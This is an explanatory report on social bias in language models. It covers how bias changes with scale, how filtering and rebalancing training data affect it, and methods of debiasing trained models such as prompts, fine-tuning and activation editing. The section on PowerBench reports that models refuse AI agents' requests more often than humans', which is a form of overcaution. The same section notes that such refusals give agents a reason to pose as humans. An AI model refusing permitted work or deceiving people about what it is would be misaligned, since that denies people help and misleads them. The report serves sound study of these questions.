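Model B's judgements move a twentieth as much, but its bias score is three times as large because they always move in the same direction. Bias scores may therefore rise with model size because larger models rank countries more consistently from one sentence to the next, even if the name has less influence on each answer. That would still matter in a system that makes thousands of decisions, because consistent errors add up instead of partly cancelling out. Publishing the differences before the division would show which explanation is right.

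### Do larger models have more coherent preferences?

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues found in 2025 that larger and more capable models had more coherent preferences. If a coherent model prefers A to B and B to C, it should also prefer A to C. The researchers repeatedly asked models to choose between two outcomes, then looked for a single set of values, called utilities, that would explain all of a model's choices. Such a set predicted the choices of larger and more capable models better.

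A model can be coherent without being biased, for example if it values every life equally. But GPT-4o's choices implied very unequal values for lives in different countries. The researchers estimated that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. This estimate covers only one model, so it does not show that such inequality grows with model size.

The ratio also comes from a formula, as nobody had to ask the model about ten Americans and one Japanese person directly. The researchers fitted a curve for the utility of saving N lives in each country:

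U(N) = a ln N + b

If a is the same for two countries, X and Y, the utilities are equal when:

N_X / N_Y = e^((b_Y − b_X)/a)

The gap b_Y − b_X measures how strongly the model favors country Y over country X, and a measures how strongly the number of lives affects its choices. With a gap of 0.46, the ratio is about 1.6 if a is 1, but about 10 if a is 0.2. A modest preference between countries can therefore produce a large ratio when the number of lives has little effect on the model's choices. Ignoring the numbers is also a fault, but it is different from valuing American lives at a tenth of Japanese lives.

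The questions also forced a choice between two options, so a model could not answer that the lives were equally valuable. The researchers asked each question in both orders, which guards against a tendency to pick the first option but does not show that the model would make the same choices in a different format.

The bias a study measures can depend on the answer format and the instructions given to the model. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) asked models about governments that restrict rights, using both a scale from 1 to 5 and open-ended answers. In a small check with four people, no model differed significantly from the human ratings on the scale, but nine of the eleven did in open-ended answers. Gemma 3 27B was among the models least willing to endorse restrictions, averaging 2.27, but its average rose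 almost to 5 when the researchers told it to defend government authority.

Samway and colleagues also cite research in which trivial format changes shifted models' answers by more than the cultural differences under study, and in which measured values only weakly predicted behaviour. These results don't disprove the finding that choices become more coherent with scale within one format, but they do mean that a ratio between the values a model assigns to different lives is weak evidence of how it would act in a hospital or an aid agency.

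The direction of the bias also varies between tests. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's answers placed a lower value on American lives than on lives in several poorer countries, whereas the models in the test with 1.9 billion data points favoured rich Western countries. The tests used different models and questions, and a model could rate a country's government highly while giving priority to people in poorer countries.

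### Refusing requests from AI agents

The most recent evidence on whether capability affects whom models help comes from *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026). The study gave 24 models from American and Chinese developers requests that would shift power, such as asking for a plan to take over a colleague's job. It varied the user's nationality, the nationality of the person who would lose power, the language of the request, and whether the user was a human or an AI agent. It measured capability by the average score on two difficult knowledge tests.

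Models refused AI agents more often than humans. For requests to take power from somebody else, they refused 21.8% of the time when the requester was human and 29.7% when it was an AI agent. In one example, an architect asked for an argument for becoming managing partner in place of a colleague. One of the 24 models refused the human, and ten refused an AI agent with the same request.

The gap between refusals of AI agents and humans widened with capability. The odds of refusing an agent were about twice the odds of refusing a human, and this ratio grew by a factor of 1.20 for each standard deviation of capability. For example, a model that refuses humans 20% of the time (odds of 0.25) would refuse agents about 33% of the time (odds of 0.5). A model one standard deviation more capable, with the same refusal rate for humans, would have a ratio of 2.4 and refuse agents 37.5% of the time (odds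 of 0.6).

The result is statistically significant but not secure, because it depends on how the AI models are weighted. The analysis gave more weight to those that often changed their answer between the human and agent versions. When Martorell and colleagues counted every model equally, the relationship with capability was no longer significant. They found no significant trend for requests that shift no power, but that trend did not differ significantly from the main one.

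It is also debatable whether developers should remove this bias. A developer may want a model to be more cautious about giving power to AI agents than to people, and a more capable model may apply that policy better. But the researchers point out that this policy gives agents a reason to pose as humans.

Models showed bias by nationality and language, but neither bias changed with capability. Models refused users from China more often than users from the US for every type of request, and they were least protective of American targets when somebody would lose power. American and Chinese models showed similar patterns. Language made a large difference within some models. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 11.8% of power-shifting requests in English and 27.6% in French. Other models were strictest in other languages, so the differences mostly cancelled out across models.

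The study covers only 24 models (22 for language), so a correlation with capability would have to reach about 0.4 to be statistically significant. The study can therefore rule out a strong trend more confidently than a moderate one.

All the main results come from models with step-by-step reasoning switched off, although many people use these models with it on. In a smaller test of eight models, reasoning sharply reduced refusals overall. The researchers did not test whether it also reduced the gap between humans and AI agents.

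### Biases that stay level or shrink

Some biases are responses to the form of a question rather than to the people it mentions. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) examines the tendency to answer towards one end of a scale regardless of the question. Personality tests can reveal this tendency because they include statements with opposite meanings, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". On a scale from 1 to 5, an anxious person might answer 5 to the first and 1 to the second. A model that answers 4 to both is leaning one point above the midpoint, which shows neither anxiety nor calm.

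This lean accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models on five personality traits, compared with 9–16% of the variation between people. Five of the 56 models gave the same answer to every statement. Among the 46 open models, which had between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, the lean shrank slightly with size. The correlations ranged from −0.14 to −0.25, and none was significant. With 46 models, a correlation has to be about 0.29 or stronger, in either direction, to be significant. The ten commercial models leaned less than the open ones on average, and the difference was significant for two of the five traits. The two groups probably differ in both fine-tuning and ability, so this comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

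The finding also matters for tests of social and political bias. If a questionnaire states every opinion in the same direction, a model that tends to agree will appear to hold those opinions. A fall in measured political bias could then mean only that newer models are less inclined to agree. Meyer and colleagues recommend balancing each test so that a model's real traits and its answering habits push its answers in opposite directions.

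The clearest improvement with size is in errors of judgement. In the study of 45 models, average resistance rose with size and then levelled off above about 32 billion parameters. But the bias closest to social stereotyping did not follow this pattern. Psychologists call it representativeness, which means judging how likely something is by how well it fits a preconception. One question describes an electrician and a therapist, one in overalls and the other in smart clothes, and asks which is the therapist. The unbiased answer is that it could be either. These are the scores for the Qwen2.5 family, where higher is better:

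| Parameters | Average of eight biases | Representativeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| 3 billion | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 7 billion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| 14 billion | 0.66 | 0.39 |
| 32 billion | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| 72 billion | 0.69 | 0.41 |

Resistance to representativeness bias was lower in the three largest models than in the smallest. The scoring may explain part of this, because it counted irrelevant answers as resisting the bias, and small models probably give more of them. Another explanation is that clothes give real information about jobs, and larger models learn this connection better and are less able to ignore it. Reasoning seems to help. QwQ-32B scored 0.59, compared with 0.40 for the ordinary Qwen2.5 model of the same size, and OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini had the highest score, 0.72. Knipper and colleagues conclude that reasoning clearly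 reduces only one bias, being swayed by how a question is framed, but these figures suggest a wider effect.

A model's own earlier answers can bias it too. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, asked 12 models for yes-or-no verdicts on computer code, online comments and meals, either in a fresh conversation or after a run of mostly "yes" or mostly "no" answers. The earlier answers changed the probability of a "no" by about five percentage points on average. The shift was roughly twice as large on items where the model was already unsure. This effect comes from the conversation and not directly from the training data. It could disadvantage a group if a company sorted applications by school or region and sent them through one long conversation.

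The effect size was 0.34 for GPT-4.1 Nano and 0.17 for GPT-5.2, a larger and newer model. Among three Anthropic models, it fell from 0.22 in the smallest to 0.17 in the largest, a difference within the margin of error. About 7% of all answers were unusable, mostly from two models, one of them Anthropic's largest. The paper's formula for its score also gives the opposite sign to the one its text assumes, so the sizes of the effects are safer to compare than their directions. Temkit treats the fall from Nano to GPT-5.2 as the only credible sign of a trend. Starting a new conversation for each item avoids the effect in models of any size.

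### How far the evidence reaches

| Bias | Compared with | Direction | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert dialect prejudice | Size | Up | Clear, but in old models |
| Open prejudice against African Americans | Size | Down | Clear, but in old models |
| Ranking of countries, politicians and companies | Size | Up, perhaps only in consistency | Small effect in 16 models |
| Refusal of AI agents | Test scores | Up | Depends on how models are weighted |
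| Refusal by nationality or language | Test scores | Level | Could miss a moderate trend |
| Answering towards one end of a scale | Size | Level or slightly down | Not significant in 46 models |
| Most errors of judgement | Size | Down, then level | Fairly strong |
| Stereotyping by appearance | Size | Level or up | One model family |
| Pull of earlier verdicts | Size and generation together | Down | One credible comparison |

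The biases that shrink as models become more capable tend to be ones that a more capable model can detect, either because the question names a group or because the prompt contains enough information to reach the right answer. The biases that persist or grow mostly depend on associations that help predict text, such as those between dialect and class or clothes and occupation. Greater capability alone should not remove such an association if nothing in training penalises its use. This explanation fits most of the results, but the studies used different models, tasks and scoring methods, and nobody has tested it directly.

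A direct test would measure open and covert bias in the same decisions across several sizes of one model family, all with the same data and fine-tuning. It would show how much and how consistently a person's group changed the decisions, with reasoning on and off. Developers often train smaller models before a large one, so they are in the best position to run this test.

Outsiders mostly have to rely on older or smaller models. The study with 1.9 billion data points used only open models because the same work on commercial ones would have cost too much. *PowerBench*, from October 2026, covers newer models than the other studies, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, but none of the strongest available in December 2026. It is unknown whether covert prejudice has continued to grow in those strongest models.

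## Does filtering or rebalancing the data remove bias?

Changing the training data can reduce bias, at least as researchers measure it in small models. In recent experiments, removing toxic sentences or balancing sentences about men and women made models less likely to favour stereotypes. But developers designed most of their filters to remove pornography, abuse or poor writing, and these filters also discard harmless text by and about minorities. A model trained on little hateful text can also be worse at recognising it.

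### How filters choose what to remove

The simplest filter removes the whole of any page that contains a word on a list, whatever the word means in context. It is therefore more likely to remove long pages. If each sentence had a 0.1% chance of containing a listed word, the filter would remove 2% of pages with 20 sentences and 39% of pages with 500.

A toxicity classifier is a model trained on text that people have labelled as abusive or acceptable. It scores each new text, and the developer removes everything above a cut-off, such as a probability of 0.8. The classifier can take some account of context, but it also learns the labellers' prejudices.

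Similarity filters, usually called quality filters, drop web pages that are too unlike those from a trusted source. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) built two in *What Are They Filtering Out?*. They trained one classifier to tell 50,000 Wikipedia documents from 50,000 random web pages, and another to recognise pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted.

Filtering with a list of blocked sites relies only on a page's address, not its text. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes a corpus that uses a list of about 3.7 million adult addresses, part of a collection normally used to control internet access in schools. Blocking a whole site also removes any harmless pages on it.

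Stranisci and Hardmeier looked for such methods in 55 technical reports on English language models and found eight approaches. Besides the four above, developers restricted themselves to trusted sources, gathered pages through chosen links, involved people in the selection, or followed an internal safety policy. Developers trained early models such as BERT on Wikipedia and books without filtering for harm. Some later developers published their filters in detail, but most recent reports give few details. Google's Gemma report has only a brief, general passage on filtering. The survey lists ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, whose reports mention no filter for harmful text. Their developers may well have used one, but outsiders cannot check what it removed.

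### The word list behind C4

The best-known case is C4, a corpus that Google researchers made from Common Crawl. They removed documents containing any word on a list originally meant to keep a search engine from suggesting "bad" words. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version made without the list. The list had removed about 8% of the documents but 21% of the text, measured in tokens, presumably because long documents are more likely to contain a listed word.

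In a sample of 100,000 removed documents, only 31% belonged to groups with mainly sexual content. Other groups were about medicine, science, law or politics. Documents that mentioned a sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than those that mentioned a race or ethnicity. When the researchers read 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", they judged 22% and 36% respectively to be harmless. Most of these removals were therefore correct, but the list also removed discussions of subjects such as same-sex marriage.

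The word list removed 42% of the documents that a classifier had labelled African American English and 32% of those labelled Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% for White-aligned English. The first figure is uncertain because native speakers later found that the classifier was wrong about most of the C4 texts they checked. Dropping the list would do little to fix the shortage of such text. By these figures, the share of documents labelled African American English would rise only from 0.07% to about 0.11%.

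### Who disappears from the data

Stranisci and Hardmeier then tested seven filters on five samples of Common Crawl, each with about 103,000 documents. They searched for people's names and looked up each person's gender and origin in Wikidata, a public database. "Post-colonial" here covers people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans. The table gives the percentage of mentions that each filter removed:

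| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Hatebase, a list of slurs | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Perspective, a toxicity classifier | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| The Pile's profanity classifier | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
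| Similarity to pages linked on Reddit | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filtering affects women most. This is broadly true of the five filters meant to remove harmful text, although Perspective affected the groups almost equally and Hatebase removed more mentions of post-colonial men than of Western women. The similarity filters had the opposite effect and removed far more text.

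Women accounted for 21.5% of all mentions before filtering. C4's word list would lower that to 21.2%, while the Reddit-based filter would raise it to 24.7%. Stranisci and Hardmeier give less weight to the similarity filters because they don't reliably find toxic text. That makes sense when judging attempts to remove harm, but a model learns from whatever text is left after all the filters have run. A developer who used both kinds could easily end up with a corpus in which women make up a larger share of mentions than before.

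Pornography also accounts for some of the women lost to the harm filters. The most common occupation among the Western women these filters removed was "pornographic actor", which was not among the five most common before filtering. For men, the most common occupations hardly changed. Whether the loss matters depends partly on how many of the removed sentences were pornographic, which the percentages don't show. The study also covers only people well known enough to be in Wikidata, most of whom are Western men.

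Filters differ greatly in what they remove. The Pile's classifier flagged only 36% of the sentences that Dolma's flagged. Text that resembles a trusted source can still be abusive. The Reddit-based filter kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of those the harm filters flagged, so the share of flagged sentences rose by about a quarter.

### Hatred and writing about hatred

In a follow-up, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) searched for words that name groups as well as for named individuals. C4's word list flagged 77% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people. It flagged 61% of sentences mentioning women and 47% of those mentioning men. These rates are so high because they cover only sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged, so they don't show how much of all writing about transgender people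 a filter would remove.

Two linguistics students also read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of the ones the filters had flagged. Dolma's classifier, for example, had flagged a sentence about how doctors examine warts. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed, so the filters may make fewer mistakes on ordinary text. The result still suggests that they remove many sentences unnecessarily.

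A better filter would separate hateful text from text about hatred. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) proposes labelling text as safe, topical or toxic. A medical article on preventing suicide is topical, while a page that romanticises suicide is toxic. By this measure, 2.1–4.1% of the text in large web corpora is toxic and 3.4–10.6% is topical. A filter that doesn't distinguish the two could therefore remove more useful text than harmful text.

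Classifying a text by how it portrays a group doesn't solve this problem. Udagawa and colleagues' method for reducing negative sentences keeps "Not every white person is racist" but may discard an accurate report of a racist assault by three white men.

### Changing the proportions

Rebalancing keeps the subject in the corpus but changes how often each group appears in it. One method, reweighting, makes some documents count more in training, usually by repeating them. In the invented corpus used earlier, "nurse" appeared with "she" in 300 windows of text and with "he" in 50. Counting each "he" window six times would make the pronouns equally common. To match a workforce in which nine in ten nurses are women, the developer would instead count each "she" window one and a half times. Reweighting can reach either target, so someone has to choose one.

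Repeating examples adds no new information. Fifty sentences about male nurses, repeated six times, still describe the same few men. Documents also mention several groups at once, so rebalancing the data for one group can unbalance it for another.

Adding new text from or about a missing group avoids the repetition, but the effect on bias depends on the source. Dodge and colleagues counted positive and negative words in paragraphs of C4 that mentioned Jewish or Arab people. The positive share was 7.5 percentage points higher for "Jewish" than for "Arab". The gap was 4.5 points in New York Times articles, and there was none in Al Jazeera articles. More text from Al Jazeera would narrow the overall gap but also bring in that outlet's slant on other subjects.

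Some evidence from another field suggests that adding good text can do more than removing bad text. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) studied how writing about AI affects a model's own behaviour. Adding text about well-behaved AI improved that behaviour, and also filtering out other discussion of AI brought only marginal further gains. Nobody has shown that the same is true of text about social groups.

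### Swapping the groups

Counterfactual augmentation creates the missing text automatically. A program copies each sentence that mentions a group, swaps the group in the copy for another, and adds the copy to the corpus. In the nurse example, copying the 300 "she" windows adds 300 "he" windows, and copying the 50 "he" windows adds 50 "she" windows, which makes 350 of each.

*Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025) gives an example that works well, in which "the guy programmed at his computer" becomes "the woman programmed at her computer". Both sentences are plausible, and a model trained on both learns that the programmer's gender is not predictable.

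The same rule turns "Before 1918, women could not vote in British parliamentary elections" into "Before 1918, men could not vote in British parliamentary elections", which is false. A model trained on both sentences would learn that they are equally likely, and so lose a fact about discrimination. Medical text has similar problems. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), which swaps patients' genders to test how models prioritise emergency cases, leaves out 22 cases involving conditions such as pregnancy or prostate disease, because the swapped versions would be clinically implausible. A developer augmenting a training corpus would need to find such exceptions among billions of sentences.

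Swapping also assumes that an even split is the right target, which suits some uses of a model better than others.

### Effects on trained models

Counting words in a corrected corpus doesn't show what a model will learn from it. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) tested what a model learns by changing part of OLMo 2's training data and repeating that part of its pretraining. They gave the model sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design" and asked which person the pronoun referred to. They selected the sentence pairs where the model was right when the pronoun fitted the stereotype and wrong when it didn't. Then they found documents that mentioned the professions in those pairs and replaced the stereotyped pronouns with the opposite ones.

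The accuracy gap shrank in both the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models, for men's and women's jobs alike. The correlations between word counts and bias described earlier could not establish a cause, but this experiment shows that changing which words appear together can change a model's bias. It does not show whether the change lasts, because the researchers altered only a short stretch of data early in pretraining and tested the models immediately afterwards. They also reversed the stereotype in those documents instead of balancing it.

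Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, trained small models from scratch on a corpus of about 100 million words where male terms were twice as common as female ones. For every sentence with a gendered word, they added a copy with the gender swapped, which made the corpus 59% larger. Bias, measured as the average of two stereotype scores, normally rose during training, but the swapped sentences largely prevented this. Adding the same number of random duplicates had only a small effect on bias, so most of the reduction came from the gender balance rather than the extra text. The results were similar across four random seeds.

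They also had another model rewrite the corpus, changing references to race and gender at random. This further reduced bias and slightly improved the language ability of the model trained on it, perhaps because the rewriting also tidied up poor sentences.

Swapping can do more damage when developers apply it to a finished model. Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, fine-tuned older models on news text with the genders swapped. In a second version, Llama 3 8B first rewrote the swapped sentences to give them more natural context. The language score is the percentage of cases in which a model prefers a meaningful sentence to a meaningless one:

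| Model and data | StereoSet (gender) | CrowS-Pairs (gender) | Language score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, original | 60.0 | 58.0 | 79.9 |
| BERT, plain swaps | 58.6 | 55.0 | 68.4 |
| BERT, swaps with context | 57.8 | 53.4 | 78.7 |
| GPT-2, original | 63.2 | 51.5 | 77.5 |
| GPT-2, plain swaps | 57.3 | 50.0 | 69.6 |
| GPT-2, swaps with context | 56.1 | 50.8 | 75.3 |

A model that chose at random would score about 50 in every column. Plain swaps moved all the scores toward 50, so some of the apparent fairness may be a loss of ability. The swaps with context are better evidence, because stereotype scores fell about as much or more while the language score barely changed for BERT and fell only slightly for GPT-2. But the rewritten text may carry the biases of the model that wrote it.

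These results are averages over many sentences. *Test-Time Fairness and Robustness in Large Language Models* (Cotta and Maddison, 2025) shows that plain counterfactual augmentation can fail when the aim is to treat each individual fairly. A company that uses a model to rank job applicants would still need to run a correspondence test.

### A case where filtering worked

Evidence on filtering is more mixed. Among the 25 data recipes described earlier, a strict quality filter raised the stereotype score for one corpus and lowered it for another, but that filter was not designed to detect prejudice.

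Before training a model, Trhlik and colleagues removed every sentence that automatic classifiers labeled toxic or hateful, about 3.4% of their corpus. This clearly reduced the model's bias and slightly harmed its language ability. Removing the same number of harmless sentences harmed language ability equally but reduced bias less, so the improvement came from removing toxic text and not just from having less text.

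When the researchers had Llama 3.3 70B rewrite the toxic sentences politely instead, bias fell surprisingly little. They suggest the rewriting may have introduced Llama's own biases. The polite versions may also have kept the prejudice of the originals. For example, "Those people are animals" might become "Those people often behave badly", which a toxicity classifier would not flag.

This is the clearest recent case of a filter working as intended, but the model was tiny by current standards, and the researchers recommend checking promising methods on larger ones. They measured the model's preferences between sentences, not how it would treat people, and they did not test whether it could still recognise abuse.

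### What a model loses with the toxic text

A model must be able to recognize hateful language to moderate comments, explain why a phrase is offensive or avoid repeating it. Shayne Longpre and colleagues found in 2023 that filtering toxic text out of pretraining data made models worse at identifying toxicity and at answering questions in most subjects.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of text from C4 and varying amounts from 4chan, an online forum known for extreme content. The 4chan posts made up as much as 25% of the data. Models trained on more 4chan text were better at recognising toxic statements.

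The models also wrote more toxic text before any correction, as one would expect. But correction worked better on them. The table compares a model trained only on C4 with one trained on 10% 4chan text. It shows how toxic their answers were to prompts about 13 demographic groups, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Correction after pretraining | C4 only | 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
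| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference tuning | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering pushes a model's internal activity away from the direction that represents a concept, in this case toxicity, while the model writes. Li and colleagues argue that a model which has seen few toxic examples doesn't represent toxicity separately from other ideas, so steering away from it disturbs those ideas too. In tiny models trained on artificial sequences, they found that the internal representations of rare patterns did overlap more with those of other patterns. Even in the model trained on 4chan, strong steering made predictions of ordinary text noticeably worse, while weak steering had little effect.

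The experiment doesn't show whether the hateful content itself helped. The 4chan posts were added to the C4 text, so the models trained on them also got more text in total and much more informal conversation. Training another model on C4 plus the same amount of harmless forum discussion would test this. Steering worked less well once 4chan posts exceeded 10% of the data.

Li and colleagues agree with Trhlik and colleagues that toxic text makes an uncorrected model worse. But they measured different things, and a model that writes fewer insults may still prefer stereotyped sentences or rate job applicants unfairly. On this evidence, removing toxic text makes more sense for a model that people will use without further training, while a developer who plans to correct the model afterwards has a reason to keep some of that text.

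Developers can also label toxic text instead of deleting it. Li and colleagues tested an earlier method that adds a toxic or non-toxic label to each training document, then asks the trained model for non-toxic text. This lowered toxicity from 41.4 to 19.0 on the same prompts, but only from 31.2 to 30.1 on a second set. According to Stranisci and Hardmeier, Meta took a related approach with Llama 3, detecting toxic text without removing it and using the information at a later stage.

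## Can bias be removed from a model that is already trained?

Developers can lower a trained model's bias on particular tests, but no method yet removes a bias reliably across tasks and prompt formats. Organisations that build on another developer's model can instruct it to be fair, train it further, or edit its internal activity while it runs. Anyone who can write the model's prompt can instruct it, but further training requires a copy of the model or a fine-tuning service from its developer. Editing requires access to the model's internals, which most commercial chatbots don't provide.

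### Telling the model to be fair

The easiest correction is to add a sentence to the prompt. Nguyen and Tan (2025) tried this on two small models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*. The models read invented profiles and answered yes or no when asked whether a university should admit the applicant or a company should hire them. Each applicant's name suggested that they were Asian, Black, Latino or White.

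The bias score compares a model's four decisions on the same qualifications. It is 0 if they all match and 50 if the model accepts two applicants and rejects two, and the researchers averaged it over all profiles. These are the results for Gemma:

| Added instruction | Admissions: bias score | Admitted | Hiring: bias score | Hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5 | 55% | 8.6 | 64% |
| Do not discriminate | 19.6 | 30% | 20.3 | 44% |
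| Do not discriminate, as it is illegal and unethical | 23.1 | 42% | 20.6 | 28% |
| It is very important that race has no influence | 5.5 | 4% | 0 | 0% |
| We do not support affirmative action | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

Telling Gemma not to discriminate made it more biased. Other instructions brought its bias score to zero, but only because Gemma then rejected everyone. Llama tended to accept everyone instead. A model that rejects or accepts everyone treats all races identically, so a bias score means little without the acceptance rate.

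The results were better in larger models. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that anti-bias instructions nearly eliminated bias in simple tests but not in more realistic hiring prompts.

A user can also ask a model to check its own reasoning. In *Self-Debias*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that reason step by step can recover from a biased step. They forced the reasoning to start with a biased claim, such as that chief executives must be dominant, which favours a male candidate. In 11.8–32.6% of cases the model then wrote a word such as "Wait" or "But", as if reconsidering, but it usually still reached the biased conclusion, which the biased opening had made more probable.

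Counting such words is a crude way to tell whether a model has noticed a problem, and the researchers had planted the biased step. The same thing happens less often when no step is planted. Qwen3-8B got 89 of 1,000 ordinary test questions wrong, and about 26 of those mistakes (29%) involved reasoning from a stereotype.

Asking four models to revise their finished answers lowered each model's average score across six fairness tests and two ability tests by 6.5 to 13.5 points. Qwen3-8B's average fell from 74.8 to 57.7 on the fairness tests, but only from 85.5 to 83.1 on the ability tests.

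### Training it further

Feng and colleagues then trained a model to correct itself, starting with about 20,000 labelled examples that pair biased reasoning with a corrected version. The training compares the two versions only from the biased step onwards, so it does not penalise sound reasoning that came before. It also rewards even progress. If r is the margin by which the model prefers the corrected version of an example, and B is the number of examples in a batch, the measure of evenness is:

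J = (Σr)² / (B × Σr²)

Two examples with margins of 2 and 2 give J = 1. Margins of 4 and 0 have the same total but give J = 0.5, so the model cannot do well by improving only on the easy examples.

The trained model averaged 78.8 on the fairness tests, 4 points above plain Qwen3-8B, but more than half of that gain came from a single test about credit. Asking the model to revise its answers had lowered its overall average before the training, and afterward raised it by 0.4 points. The training fixed the self-correction that had failed when the model was simply instructed to do it, but the gain in fairness was modest.

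A correction can also fail when the question changes form. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) used 2,019 matched pairs of tweets in African American English and standard American English. Three models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence, rudeness and laziness, first alone and then alongside its matched version.

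All three models generally rated the standard English versions more favourably, and the gap widened when they rated both versions together. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect size rose by 52%. A model that rates two tweets separately may give both a 3 for intelligence while being slightly less confident about one of them, and a direct comparison can turn that slight difference into different scores. Employers who use a model to rank a shortlist are asking for this kind of comparison. The test probably exaggerates the effect, though, because the two tweets differ in little except dialect, whereas real applicants differ in many ways.

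The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to give both versions of a tweet the score it had originally given the standard English version. When the model scored single tweets, the gap shrank for six of the 12 traits and grew for the other six. When it saw both versions side by side, the gap shrank for four traits and grew for eight, including intelligence and laziness. The paper's lists of which traits improved on single tweets are inconsistent, so the count is more reliable than the lists.

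One likely reason for the weak transfer is that the training targets were scores for single tweets. A model can learn to give a particular tweet a 3 without learning to ignore dialect when it compares two people. Adding side-by-side examples to the training set would test this explanation. Kondapally and colleagues also tried instructing the model to rate fairly. This sometimes worked better than fine-tuning, but the effect varied with the wording and from run to run.

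### Editing the model's internal activity

Editing changes the numbers that pass through the model as it processes and generates text, but leaves the parameters unchanged. It relies on a concept direction, which researchers can find in the same way as a persona vector. Karvonen and Marks ran models on texts that differed in a person's apparent race or gender, averaged the numbers at each layer for each group, and subtracted one group's average from the other's. They also adjusted for how much each number normally varies, then scaled the result to a length of 1.

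Call this direction u. If v is the activity for a new input, v·u is the input's position along the direction. Erasure removes that position entirely:

v′ = v − (v·u)u

The midpoint edit moves the input to b, the point halfway between the two groups' average positions:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Suppose group A's average position is 3 and group B's is 1, so that b is 2.

| | Before | After erasure | After the midpoint edit |
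|---|---|---|---|
| Group A's average | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Group B's average | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| An input from group A | 3.4 | 0 | 2 |

Either edit gives every input the same position, so the next layer cannot use this direction to tell the groups apart. But the midpoint edit does less damage because it makes smaller changes and keeps the activity in its normal range. Erasure moves a typical member of group A three times as far, to 0, which in this example lies beyond group B's average. The model's activity rarely reaches that range, and later layers were trained on positions around 1 to 3. If the averages had been 1 and −1, the midpoint would have been 0 and the two edits would have been identical.

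In early trials by Karvonen and Marks, erasure worked on Gemma-2 27B and Mistral Small 24B but left Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. The midpoint edit worked on all of these models. It lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 points for Mistral, 0.5 for Gemma-2, 1.1 for the larger Gemma-3 and 3.7 for the smaller one.

### The race-subspace study

A model may spread information about race over many directions. Nguyen and Tan therefore looked for a "race subspace", a set of 500 directions among the 2,048 dimensions of one layer in Gemma. The search works by swapping:

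1. Run the model on two applicants and record the activity for each.
2. Replace the part of applicant 2's activity that lies in the subspace with applicant 1's.
3. Adjust the subspace until the model decides on applicant 2 as it would if that person had applicant 1's name.

With the best subspaces, the decision after the swap matched the intended one about 85% of the time. The researchers then tried two edits, averaging and erasure. Averaging replaces each applicant's values in the subspace with the average over all races, much like the midpoint edit. Erasure removes those values.

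| Edit to Gemma | Admissions: bias score | Admitted | Hiring: bias score | Hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5 | 55% | 8.6 | 64% |
| Averaging over races | 5.8 | 60% | 5.3 | 67% |
| Erasing the race subspace | 2.6 | 63% | 0 | 0% |
| Erasing 500 random directions | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

Averaging cut the bias score by 57% in admissions and 37% in hiring, without much change in how many applicants Gemma accepted. Erasure reduced bias more than averaging in admissions, but it made Gemma reject everyone in hiring. Erasing random directions also made Gemma reject everyone, so the rejections seem to come from general damage to the model rather than from removing race.

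Even the successful edit left a gap. Before averaging, Gemma admitted 62% of White and 50% of Black applicants. Afterwards it admitted 57.5% of White and 63% of Black applicants, a smaller gap that favored Black applicants.

The subspace found in admissions also reduced bias in hiring, by 63%. It failed when the researchers changed the prompt from a paragraph to a bulleted list, and averaging then cut the admission rate from 41% to about 4%. When the profile stated the applicant's race, averaging reduced bias, but so did replacing all of the layer's activity with an average, so little of the reduction can be attributed to the race subspace. In Llama, averaging cut bias by 32% in admissions but did not work in hiring, and it transferred even less well to new settings.

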